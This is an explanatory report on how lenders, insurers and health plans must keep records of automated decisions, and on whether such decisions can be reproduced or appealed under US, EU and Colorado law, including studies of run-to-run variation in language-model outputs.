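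Insurers must archive electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, and must produce them quickly. Rhode Island normally gives insurers five working days to answer an examiner's follow-up request, and Missouri gives ten calendar days. Missing the deadline is a violation unless the insurer shows it couldn't reasonably have met it. If a vendor holds the records, a written agreement must require the vendor to keep them.

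The insurance recordkeeping rules have two weaknesses. Under Missouri's rule, an insurer doesn't have to create records that never existed, so an adjuster who approves a software recommendation without writing anything down may leave little for an examiner to read. The files are also meant for examiners, and Rhode Island's rule gives customers no right to sue over a missing record.

States differ more on how long records must be kept than on what they must contain. If the homeowner's claim closed in June 2026, an insurer could discard the file at the end of 2029 in Missouri, 2030 in Rhode Island and 2031 in New Hampshire. NAIC's *State Laws on Records Maintenance* (2024) lists other periods, including five years for insurers' records in California. Connecticut requires health insurers to keep records of grievances about denials for six years.

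### Ten years of records, or whatever is relevant

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a Medicare Advantage plan to agree in its contract with CMS to keep records for ten years. The records must let CMS evaluate the "quality, appropriateness and timeliness of services performed under the contract". But the list of what they must include is almost entirely financial, such as tax returns, cash flow statements and the costs behind the plan's bid. It doesn't mention coverage decisions or the software used to make them.

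A plan would have a weak argument that an MRI it refused was never a service performed, because the same contract requires it to follow the rules on coverage decisions and appeals, and to hand over any additional relevant information that CMS may require. Federal inspectors may examine the plan's computer systems, medical records and patient care documentation, and the records of its contractors and subcontractors, including any company that runs review software for the plan. But the contract terms don't specifically require the plan to save the model version or a record of the physician's clicks.

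The inspectors' rights last for ten years after the final contract period ends or an audit is completed, whichever is later. A dispute or an allegation of fraud can extend retention until six years after it is resolved. So inspectors could examine a 2026 denial in the late 2030s, when the plan may no longer use the same software.

ERISA's claims regulation takes almost the opposite approach. It sets no retention period but defines in detail what a patient may see. If her employer's plan refuses the scan, she can have free copies of everything "relevant" to her claim. Under the definition in the eCFR, a record is relevant if it meets any of these tests:

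- The plan relied on it in making the decision.
- Someone submitted, considered or generated it "in the course of making the benefit determination", even if the plan didn't rely on it.
- It shows that the plan followed its own safeguards for consistent decisions.
- It states the plan's policy or guidance on the denied treatment for her diagnosis, even if the plan didn't rely on it.

The second test matters most for software. A plan may be able to leave a model's score out of the denial notice if the physician never saw it, but the claimant can still ask for the score because it was generated in the course of deciding the claim. The same goes for a "recommend denial" label and for a log showing that the physician had the claimant's chart open for eight seconds.

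The Department of Labor took a similarly broad view in a letter of June 2021. An insurer had refused to give a claimant the recording of a telephone call because it made such recordings for quality assurance and kept them outside the claim file. The department said neither reason justified the refusal. The purpose of a recording doesn't matter if the insurer made it in the course of deciding the claim, and a quality-assurance purpose favours disclosure because such material can show whether the plan followed its safeguards. The letter is guidance and concerns a recording rather than a model, but an insurer that withheld its software logs because it filed them under "system monitoring" would be making much the same argument.

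A patient's right to see a plan's records covers only those that still exist. She has at least 180 days to appeal, so a plan that deleted its logs after 90 days would be unable to supply them for a later appeal. A different part of ERISA requires plans to keep the records behind their official reports for six years, but that covers claim files only to the extent that they are needed to verify the reports.

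### Logs under the AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written with software in mind. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. Since a major change to a model is a modification, this rule comes closer than any of the others to requiring a version history.

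Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not clearly require a record of each decision. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Because the article has no such list for credit models, a provider could argue that it need only log errors, updates and average scores, not an applicant's card balance or the underwriter's name.

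Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires a company that supplies a system to keep the logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for a company that uses the system. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. These rules will not apply to credit models before December 2027.

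Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a lending decision. If a refused applicant in Vienna asks for an explanation after a year, a lender that has deleted the logs may be unable to describe the procedure it actually applied to her. She could argue that an "appropriate" period for a lending system must be long enough to cover such requests, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

Logs also contain little information about the quality of human review. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It suggests recording the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

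### When privacy law requires deletion

The GDPR probably limits how far companies can fill these gaps by keeping everything for longer. It lets them keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their purpose, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, points out that logs of decisions about individuals are probably personal data. On the day it ruled on SCHUFA's scores, the CJEU also held that credit agencies could not keep information about discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. SCHUFA had been keeping it for three years, while the register kept it for six months.

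Such limits reduce the risk of theft, since a prior authorization file may contain years of medical history and can be stolen for as long as the company keeps it. A company that holds old files may also be tempted to train new models on them. But early deletion may most hurt the person the data describe, because she can't show that the company used a wrong figure if the figure is gone. Under the GDPR, her right to have data erased doesn't apply where someone needs them to bring or defend a legal claim. A lender can therefore justify keeping a refusal file until the time for suing has passed, though the mere chance that the file will be useful later is not a comparable reason.

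A company can avoid much of the conflict by treating the model and the person's data separately. A points scorecard contains no personal data, so privacy law doesn't prevent the lender from keeping every version indefinitely. A complex model may need more care, because some can reveal records from their training data. For the borrower, the lender could keep a small file with her three input values, the score, the version number and the letter. In the United States, it would also need to keep her credit report for the first 25 months.

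A health plan can discard less. ERISA gives the patient access to whatever the plan considered, so if the reviewer consulted her whole chart, the plan should keep the whole chart for as long as she can appeal or sue. A plan that shows its reviewers only the notes they need will have less to store.

A firm must also keep each version of a model for as long as it keeps any file that depends on it. If a lender uses a scorecard until December 2027 and keeps each refusal file for six years, it will need that version until December 2033, even though the retention period for the earliest refusals will have ended years before.

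## Whether a past decision can be reproduced

To reproduce a past decision, a company needs everything in this table as it stood on the day of the decision. A lender that has kept every version of its scorecard may still be unable to rerun an old refusal, because the refusal also depended on the other items.

| What to freeze | What goes wrong if the company uses today's version |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The credit report shows balances from after the decision |
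| Data-preparation code | New code treats a missing credit age as zero, where the old code used an average |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining has shifted the score |
| Cut-offs and business rules | The score matches but the outcome doesn't |
| Software and hardware settings | The computer rounds differently, or a language model gets different instructions |
| Vendor components | The vendor has updated or withdrawn its model |
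| The human step | The reviewer remembers the case, or has left the company |

A lender that uses a simple scorecard can save nearly all of this in a few files, but no company can save a human reviewer's judgment in a form that can be rerun. A health plan can store the notes its physician read and the reasons he wrote down. If he reads the same chart again and reaches the same conclusion, though, nobody can tell whether he judged it afresh or remembered his answer. The plan can only reconstruct his part of the decision from the file.

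### A loan refused by two points

In an invented example, a lender refused an applicant on 3 March 2026 with a score of 618, against a cut-off of 620. The lender's model starts everyone at 560 points. It adds 60 for no missed payments and 8 for each year of credit history, then subtracts half a point for each percentage point of the card limits in use. She had four years of history and was using 68% of her limits, so she scored 560 + 60 + 32 − 34 = 618.

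She complains in October, and the lender runs her application again.

| Run | Share of limits in use | Points per year of history | Score | Outcome at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 68% | 8 | 618 | Refusal |
| New credit report, original model | 52% | 8 | 626 | Approval |
| Original report, retrained model | 68% | 9 | 622 | Approval |

Rerunning the application with a new credit report or a retrained model doesn't explain why the lender refused the applicant in March. She has paid down her cards since then, so the new report might lead the lender to think it refused her by mistake. Her March figures would pass under the retrained model, but the lender wasn't using that model in March.

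A new report can also differ because the credit bureau has corrected an error. If she was really using 52% of her limits in March, the lender's model worked as designed but used a wrong figure. The lender needs the old report to show what data its software used, and the corrected one to decide whether she should have received the loan.

Even a matching score does not prove that the lender has reproduced the original decision. If her balances had instead risen to 76% of her limits, the new report and the retrained model together would give 560 + 60 + 36 − 38 = 618, which is the original score, although neither was used in the original decision.

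*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. Han fitted a simple credit model to 5,808 home-equity credit applications, then refitted it to a larger set of 7,745. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well but gave different decisions in 23 cases. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 cut-off between refusal and referral to a person. In all 23 cases, the first version's estimate was within 0.0161 of a cut-off.

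Each version of the model gave the same answer every time Han ran it. A lender that had kept only the new version could therefore show that its model gave consistent answers but could not reproduce the refusal. Han reproduced it with the old version. He could also test the stated reasons by changing one factor at a time and checking that the refusal became a referral.

### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

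A scorecard gives the same answer whenever its inputs and points are the same, but a language model may give different answers to the same input even if the company has changed nothing.

The same input can produce different outputs partly because the software deliberately uses chance. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favoring more likely tokens. This is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

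Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that setting a language model's temperature to zero does not, in practice, make its answers reproducible. The company sent the large open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

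The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,230 one at a time, it gets 1,234 each time and rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model does billions of these additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it outputs.

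A language model can produce different text from the same input because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The summary of a patient's chart can therefore depend on how busy the service was when the health plan sent the chart. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips (GPUs), which may finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't happen when a language model produces text. Repeating one calculation on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

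Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size. With this *batch-invariant* method, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest cause of differing answers, and describes how developers added the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

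A company that rents a model from a cloud service can't install this fix itself. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of clinical notes, got varying results from models on Amazon's Bedrock service even at temperature zero. Another likely cause it lists is that the service may send identical requests to different kinds of hardware. Bedrock's interface also offered no *seed*, a number that makes random choices repeatable, although a seed would control only the sampling.

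Vendors may also withdraw the settings that a replay depends on. When Han sent Claude Opus 5 a request with the temperature at zero, the service rejected it with a message that the setting was "deprecated".

### How often the decision itself changes

Two differently worded summaries do no harm if they lead to the same decision. The test closest to prior authorization comes from medical device regulation, where reviewers also compare long documents with written requirements. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models from three providers, with each model accessed through two services). Every request asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki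 repeated each request five times on each of two days.

Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their answer to at least one request. In the least stable deployment, five runs within a single day gave differing answers on 18 of the 70 requests, and any two runs had about a 14% chance of disagreeing on a request. On one request, a model answered "Satisfied" once and "Not satisfied" once, quoting different studies from the same document, and couldn't decide in the other three runs. A model that checks a chart for six weeks of physiotherapy could fail in the same way if the therapist's notes are scattered through it.

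The passages quoted as evidence changed more often than the answers when requests were rerun. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed directly through Anthropic, changed its answer on 11 requests and the passages it relied on in 23. A health plan that stores only "criterion not met" would have no record of the quoted passages, the part of the output most likely to differ on a rerun.

Suzuki's results also show why a record needs more than the model's name. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its output on 31 requests when accessed through Anthropic, but on only two through Amazon. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answers all day, then changed one or two of them the next day under the same name. An unannounced update by the vendor could explain the change, but Suzuki could observe the services only from outside and doesn't attribute the change to an update.

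In lending, Han found much less variation between runs. He gave models 32 invented financial cases, some of them credit applications. One hosted model departed from its usual decision in 1 of 320 runs and another in 1 of 960. In the second departure, the model changed a clear approval to a referral and gave a plausible reason based on a single missed payment. Han treats the two departures as proof that a hosted model can change its answer, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens. Suzuki's requests contained between 12,000 and 500,000 characters of real documents, which probably gave the models more opportunities to find different evidence.

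Changes between versions mattered more. Han ran the 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The first two releases gave the same decisions. In the third and fourth, about 3 of the 32 decisions differed from the originals, but the set of affected cases was not the same in both. Every change was towards caution, so a newer release might refer a borrower to a person when the old one would have approved her. A lender couldn't tell from the overall figure which of its old decisions the update had affected.

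Decisions also vary more when several models pass work to one another. Han ran 32 real credit applications through a small open model without fixing the temperature. A single call gave its most common decision 86% of the time, while a chain of ten software agents did so only 62% of the time.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that two small models were fully consistent on financial tasks at temperature zero, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the models' design. Suzuki's results give a reason to doubt that, because whether one open model was reproducible depended on how he ran it. On his own server, with eight senders at once and the batch-invariant method on, all 350 outputs matched. With the method off, the wording of the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the answer itself varied on five. The method added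 18% to the running time.

Suzuki then built a system around that model that handled everything from reading scanned pages to checking quotations. It gave identical results for 776 assessments after interruptions, on different days and on a second machine with the same type of GPU, but 34 answers changed on another type of GPU.

Some developers accept that a model's answers vary and try to limit the effect. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that runs its model several times on the same record and takes the most common answer. This makes an unusual answer less likely to become the final one, but it multiplies the cost of running the model. Close cases can still produce different results when repeated, and the method can't reproduce a decision once the vendor has retired the model.

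### Rerunning the system or keeping a full record

A company can prepare for later questions about a decision by keeping the system that made it in working order, or by writing a complete record at the time.

| | Exact replay | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The stored system turns these inputs into this output | What the software produced and what people did, if the record is complete and honest |
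| What it costs | Engineering, slower processing, and upkeep of old software and hardware | Storage, security and the discipline to log every step |
| How it fails | A vendor retires the model, the hardware disappears, or one component is missing | Someone omits a field or alters an entry, or a later question needs a new run |

The main advantage of replay is that an investigator can lower the card balance, leave everything else alone and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. She couldn't learn this from a stored score of 618. Replay also helps a company that is planning an update. Suzuki points out that if a system gives identical results on identical inputs, any difference after a change must come from that change, so the company can list every affected case.

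But a perfect replay is weak evidence that a decision was good. In one of Han's tests, a small model at temperature zero reproduced its full output for all 32 real credit applications. It had approved all of them, including 12 that his earlier credit model refused.

Decisions also become harder to replay over time. Suzuki notes that manufacturers must keep technical documents for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, while vendors retire hosted models on a few months' notice. Medicare Advantage plans, which keep records for ten years, face the same problem. Suzuki recommends archiving the model weights, software and drivers with the records, which in practice means using a model the company can run itself. Once the right type of GPU is no longer available, the company can consult only the stored outputs.

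Suzuki considers a stored record the weaker of the two because it can't show that the approved system still gives the same result. That is a fair criticism for a manufacturer checking its own tools, but it matters less to the applicant with 618 points, who wants to know what happened in March and whether the decision was right. A complete record can show what happened even if the lender has since replaced the whole system, and it gives a reviewer the facts needed to judge the decision.

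The two designs also work well together. In the patient's MRI case, the plan could store the language model's finding of "four weeks of physiotherapy" and the passages it quoted, so that an auditor could check them against the chart and rerun only the six-week rule. This works only if the plan stores the output of every step that it can't repeat. Han shows that when one agent summarises a file for the next and leaves out the applicant's second income, nobody can detect the omission from the final decision.

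A record is useful in a dispute only if the other side can trust it. A *tamper-evident log* uses hashes to make later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone at the lender later changes 618 to 608, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the lender should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The log still can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every decision.

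### What each legal duty implies

None of the main duties in credit, insurance or health coverage expressly requires a company to rerun a past decision and get the same output. Most require accurate reasons, records good enough to reconstruct what happened, or a fresh decision.

| Duty | What it implies | Does the text compel this? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B, reasons for refusal | Accurate reasons | Yes |
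| Regulation B, record retention | Partial reconstruction | Yes for the applicant's information; inference for the model version |
| State insurance file rules | Reconstruction | Yes; inference for old pricing models |
| NAIC's bulletin on AI | Some attention to reproducibility | Guidance, with no definition |
| FCRA, notice of a higher insurance price | A price calculated with credit set to neutral | Inference from the *Safeco* ruling |
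| GDPR, Article 15 | An accurate account of the procedure applied | Yes, as the CJEU reads it; inference for a working copy of the model |
| AI Act, logs | Partial reconstruction | Yes for system events, once the rules apply; inference for individual decisions |
| ERISA, denial notice and access to records | Accurate reasons and partial reconstruction | Yes for existing records; inference that the plan must preserve software logs |
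| Medicare Advantage, denials and records | Accurate reasons and partial reconstruction | Yes for the reasons; inference for software logs |
| Appeals, and human review under the Consumer Credit Directive | A fresh decision | Yes |

Some provisions impose less of a duty to rerun past decisions than their wording suggests. In CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender's ability to "regenerate all pertinent information" means the ability to reprint documents, such as a refusal notice, from stored data. The AI Act, as Suzuki quotes it, requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", where "those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change.

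The Federal Reserve's April 2026 model-risk guidance isn't enforceable and excludes generative AI. The checks it describes compare a model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid, and don't involve rerunning an individual applicant's file. Han therefore overstates the current position for US banks by saying that a lender must be able to show how it produced a decision "under model-risk guidance".

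Suzuki describes a stricter rule in a draft EU annex on drug manufacturing, which is still under consultation. The annex would cover only models "with a deterministic output", meaning that identical inputs give identical results, and would keep language models out of critical uses. Lending and insurance rules contain nothing similar.

In a few situations, a company may need to rerun its model even though no rule says so. An insurer has to know what price it would have charged if the customer's credit had been neutral, and a European lender that gives a counterfactual has to know whether lower balances would have changed the decision. Both could do the extra calculation when they make the decision and store the result, so they wouldn't need to keep the old system for this purpose. That doesn't work for questions nobody anticipated. If a refused borrower disputes one of the stated reasons,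 the best evidence may be a test on the old model that nobody thought to run at the time.

Among health coverage rules, ERISA's consistency requirement comes closest to requiring that a decision be reproducible. Under eCFR's *§ 2560.503-1 Claims procedure*, an employer plan needs safeguards "designed to ensure and to verify" that its decisions follow the plan documents and, where appropriate, that it treats similar claimants alike. The rule doesn't address whether software must give the same answer when it processes one chart twice. Still, a model that gives different answers for the same chart may also treat two identical patients differently. If the model's answer leads directly to denials, a plan that never tested for this would struggle to show that its safeguards worked. The argument is weaker if the model is only used to choose which physician gets the file.

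Averaging a model's answers over several runs would create more records for the patient to request, because ERISA lets her see whatever the plan generated while deciding her claim. If a plan ran its model five times on an MRI request and got "criterion not met" three times and "criterion met" twice, she could ask for all five answers. The two "criterion met" answers would be useful in her appeal, and she would not have seen them if the plan had stored only a single result.

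The plan doesn't need to run the old model for the appeal itself, because the reviewer has to decide afresh whether her plan covers the scan. Human review of a refused loan in Europe is similar. If the bank's employee only reruns the software and gets 618 again, the borrower still hasn't had the human assessment she asked for.

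## How a decision is re-examined after a complaint or appeal

A patient whose health plan refuses a scan can make the plan reconsider, and can often then take the case to an outside doctor. US credit law gives a refused borrower reasons but no general right of appeal. She can get an error in her credit report corrected, but the lender doesn't have to reopen her application. From January 2027 a Colorado law will give some borrowers a right to human review.

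| Route | Who looks again | Weight given to the first decision | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal under ERISA | Someone at the plan who didn't make the first decision | None | 30 days before treatment; 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent external review | A clinician at an outside review organisation | None | 45 days; 72 hours if urgent |
| Medicare Advantage, first appeal | A physician at the plan who took no part in the denial | None required | 30 days before treatment; 72 hours if urgent |
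| Medicare Advantage, second appeal | An outside company that CMS hires | None required | The same |
| Credit-report dispute | The credit bureau and the company that supplied the data | The loan decision is not reviewed | 30 days, sometimes 45 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A trained person who can override the decision | The reviewer may not default to the software's output | 45 days, under draft rules |

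### Appeals inside an employer plan

If an employer's health plan refuses to cover an MRI, the patient has at least 180 days to appeal. ERISA's claims regulation requires a "full and fair review" by someone who didn't make the first decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer must give the first decision no deference, and so has to decide anew whether the plan covers the scan, even if the first physician had reasonable grounds for refusing it. On medical questions, the plan must consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and wasn't consulted the first time.

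The patient can send new evidence, which the reviewer must consider. Suppose she had done two weeks of physiotherapy at another clinic, but the plan never received the notes. The software counted the weeks correctly from the records it had, and the first physician applied the criterion correctly, but with those two weeks included, she had met the six-week requirement.

The regulation requires a different person to review the appeal, but it does not require different software. If a language model left another clinic's notes out of the chart summary it wrote for the first physician, it may leave them out again when it summarises the patient's chart for the appeal. Two independent reviewers would then make the same mistake. A plan can avoid this by giving the appeal reviewer the chart itself.

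Affordable Care Act rules also require most employer health plans to tell a patient about any new reason for refusal, and any new evidence the plan generates during the appeal, early enough for her to respond before the final decision. This applies, for example, if the reviewer accepts that she has done six weeks of physiotherapy but now wants to refuse because she hasn't had an X-ray. If the plan runs its model again on her chart, it would probably have to send her the result without waiting for her to ask.

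A health plan may require a patient to appeal twice before suing, but if the patient hasn't had the treatment yet, the plan then has only 15 days to decide each appeal. If the plan breaks the appeal rules in more than a minor way, the patient can usually treat the appeal as finished and sue.

### Independent external review

After the plan's final decision, the patient has four months to ask for external review under the Affordable Care Act. This review covers denials that involve medical judgment and some retroactive cancellations of coverage. The external reviewer decides whether a denial involved medical judgment, so a plan can't avoid review just by giving the denial an administrative code.

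States run external review for most insurance policies, while most self-funded employer plans use a federal process. In the federal process, a plan must contract with at least three accredited review organisations and rotate cases among them, and it may not reward an organisation for upholding denials. The reviewer isn't bound by the plan's conclusions, and considers the patient's records, her doctor's recommendation, the plan's terms and suitable medical guidelines, as well as the plan's own criteria unless they conflict with its terms or the law.

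If the external reviewer decides for the patient, the plan must cover the scan without delay, even if it intends to go to court. This makes external review the strongest remedy most patients have short of a lawsuit. It may not help a patient whose plan excludes a treatment outright, because applying the exclusion may not require medical judgment.

### Medicare Advantage appeals

A Medicare Advantage patient has 65 days from the date on the denial notice to ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan upholds any part of the denial, it must automatically forward the case to an outside review company. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge if the disputed care is worth about $200 or more, then to the Medicare Appeals Council, and finally to a federal court if it is worth about $2,000 or more.

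Patients have a faster way to appeal when a plan ends coverage of a nursing home stay or home care that is already under way. They can appeal to a quality improvement organisation, an independent group of clinicians under contract with Medicare, by noon on the day before coverage ends, and it normally decides within a few days. A patient whose plan relied on a prediction of how long her recovery should take would use this route.

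KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, and that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

Figures for 2025 come from a separate KFF analysis of data that insurers now have to post on their websites. *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, lists the results:

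| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, 2025 | 18% | 43% |

In the two Medicare Advantage rows, the 2024 figures cover all requests and come from insurers' reports to CMS. The 2025 denial rates cover only non-urgent requests at 14 insurers across the three markets, according to MedCity News (2026). Because of these differences, the rows don't show that denials rose by half in a year.

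### What a reversal rate measures

The 2024 figures cover only the denials that someone chose to appeal. People don't make that choice at random, so the figures don't establish that four in five of all denials were wrong.

Two plans can report the same reversal rate on appeal even if one issues far more wrong denials. Suppose each plan issues 1,000 denials, receives 100 appeals and reverses 80 of them, a reversal rate of 80%. At one plan, 100 of the denials (10%) were wrong, and doctors spotted and appealed 80 of those. At the other, 800 (80%) were wrong, but most of the patients were too ill to appeal or didn't know they could.

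In 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. Nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that were not appealed, so the data don't show how many of those were correct.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer might have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later, though the patient still had to wait. Reversal rates vary among insurers, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A very high rate could mean that an insurer's first reviews are careless, or that it approves almost any request that is appealed.

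Measuring the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage organisations had issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, according to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. The 13% is a much better estimate of how often insurers wrongly refused care, though it predates much of the current software.

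In June 2026 the inspector general reported that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations had denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing care overall, with individual insurers' denial rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). These differences would help an auditor decide which insurers to sample first, though they don't show which insurers were wrong.

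### Disputes over credit reports

If the borrower's card balances were really 25% of her limits, not 85%, she can dispute the figure with the credit bureau under the FCRA. The bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the figure, which must also investigate. If the figure is wrong or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. If the bureau sides with the company, she can add a short statement to her file.

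The company's investigation is often limited to comparing the bureau's figure with its own records, so it may confirm an error that began in those records. The consumer's best protection is to send documents that contradict the figure, such as a card statement, which the company then has to account for.

When an applicant successfully disputes data in her credit report, the lender's decision stands, and the lender has no duty to score her again. If she asks, the bureau must send the correction to the lender, provided the lender received her report within the past six months. Regulation B requires a lender that is weighing an applicant's credit history to consider, at her request, information showing that the history misrepresents her. That duty applies when the lender evaluates an application and doesn't expressly require the lender to reopen one it has refused.

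Many lenders voluntarily reconsider a refusal. If a lender won't, the applicant has to apply again and be assessed on the current scorecard and her current finances. A European applicant, by contrast, can ask for a human review of the original refusal under the Consumer Credit Directive.

The homeowner with the burst pipe has no general right to an internal appeal either. He can send his insurer new evidence, such as a plumber's report, or complain to the state insurance department. The department can make the insurer respond and can act on violations, but it usually can't decide a factual dispute about when a pipe began to leak, so he may have to sue to resolve it.

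### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the new act drops the earlier one's duties of care and risk assessments and instead requires notices about individual decisions.

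The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that "materially influences" a decision about lending, insurance, health care, housing, jobs or several other subjects. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking someone. The act does not cover software that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer.

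After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to give the person a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, developer, version number (if there is one) and data sources. She can then ask for two things:

- instructions for obtaining the personal data behind the decision and correcting factual errors, though the company doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores
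- a meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

A meaningful review must be done by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer also needs to know the main factors behind the output. The company must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. These may include version identifiers and change logs, but the act doesn't require either.

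Of the three people in this report's examples, only the borrower gains much from Colorado's new act. She would have rights to correction and human review, which federal credit law doesn't give her. Her lender can use its federal refusal notice for the Colorado disclosure if it adds the missing information, but this concession covers only notices, so she would keep both rights. According to Mondaq, the 2024 act would have conditionally exempted some federally regulated entities, and the new act drops those exemptions.

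The act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's 2021 law on external data and algorithms, which mainly addresses discrimination. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology. The homeowner would therefore have no right under it to a review of his fraud score. Health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act, so the patient would get only a general notice that her plan uses advanced technologies. Unlike the homeowner, she has better appeal rights outside the act.

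Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the borrower can't sue under it if the lender ignores her request. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

#### The attorney general's draft rules

The strength of the right to review will depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt before 1 January. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, follows the ERISA model in requiring, whenever feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The draft goes further than ERISA by forbidding the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review.

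Under the draft, the company has 45 days to complete the review and give reasons based on the person's own evidence, not on the system's general logic. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse outcome during the review. It must also record who reviewed the case, what evidence they used and why they reached their decision, with timestamps that would reveal a review lasting only eight seconds.

The company needs specific evidence to refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. The draft requires weighing the harm to the person, and whether it can be reversed, against the cost of the review, the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. A review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, such as housing. Most personal loans wouldn't qualify for this presumption.

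The draft would also treat a company as breaking the disclosure rule if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons its software influenced the outcome. Federal credit law has left this point open. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft keeps the January date and offers companies only a statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the duty to comply. At a hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy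 organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

#### The lawsuit against the earlier act

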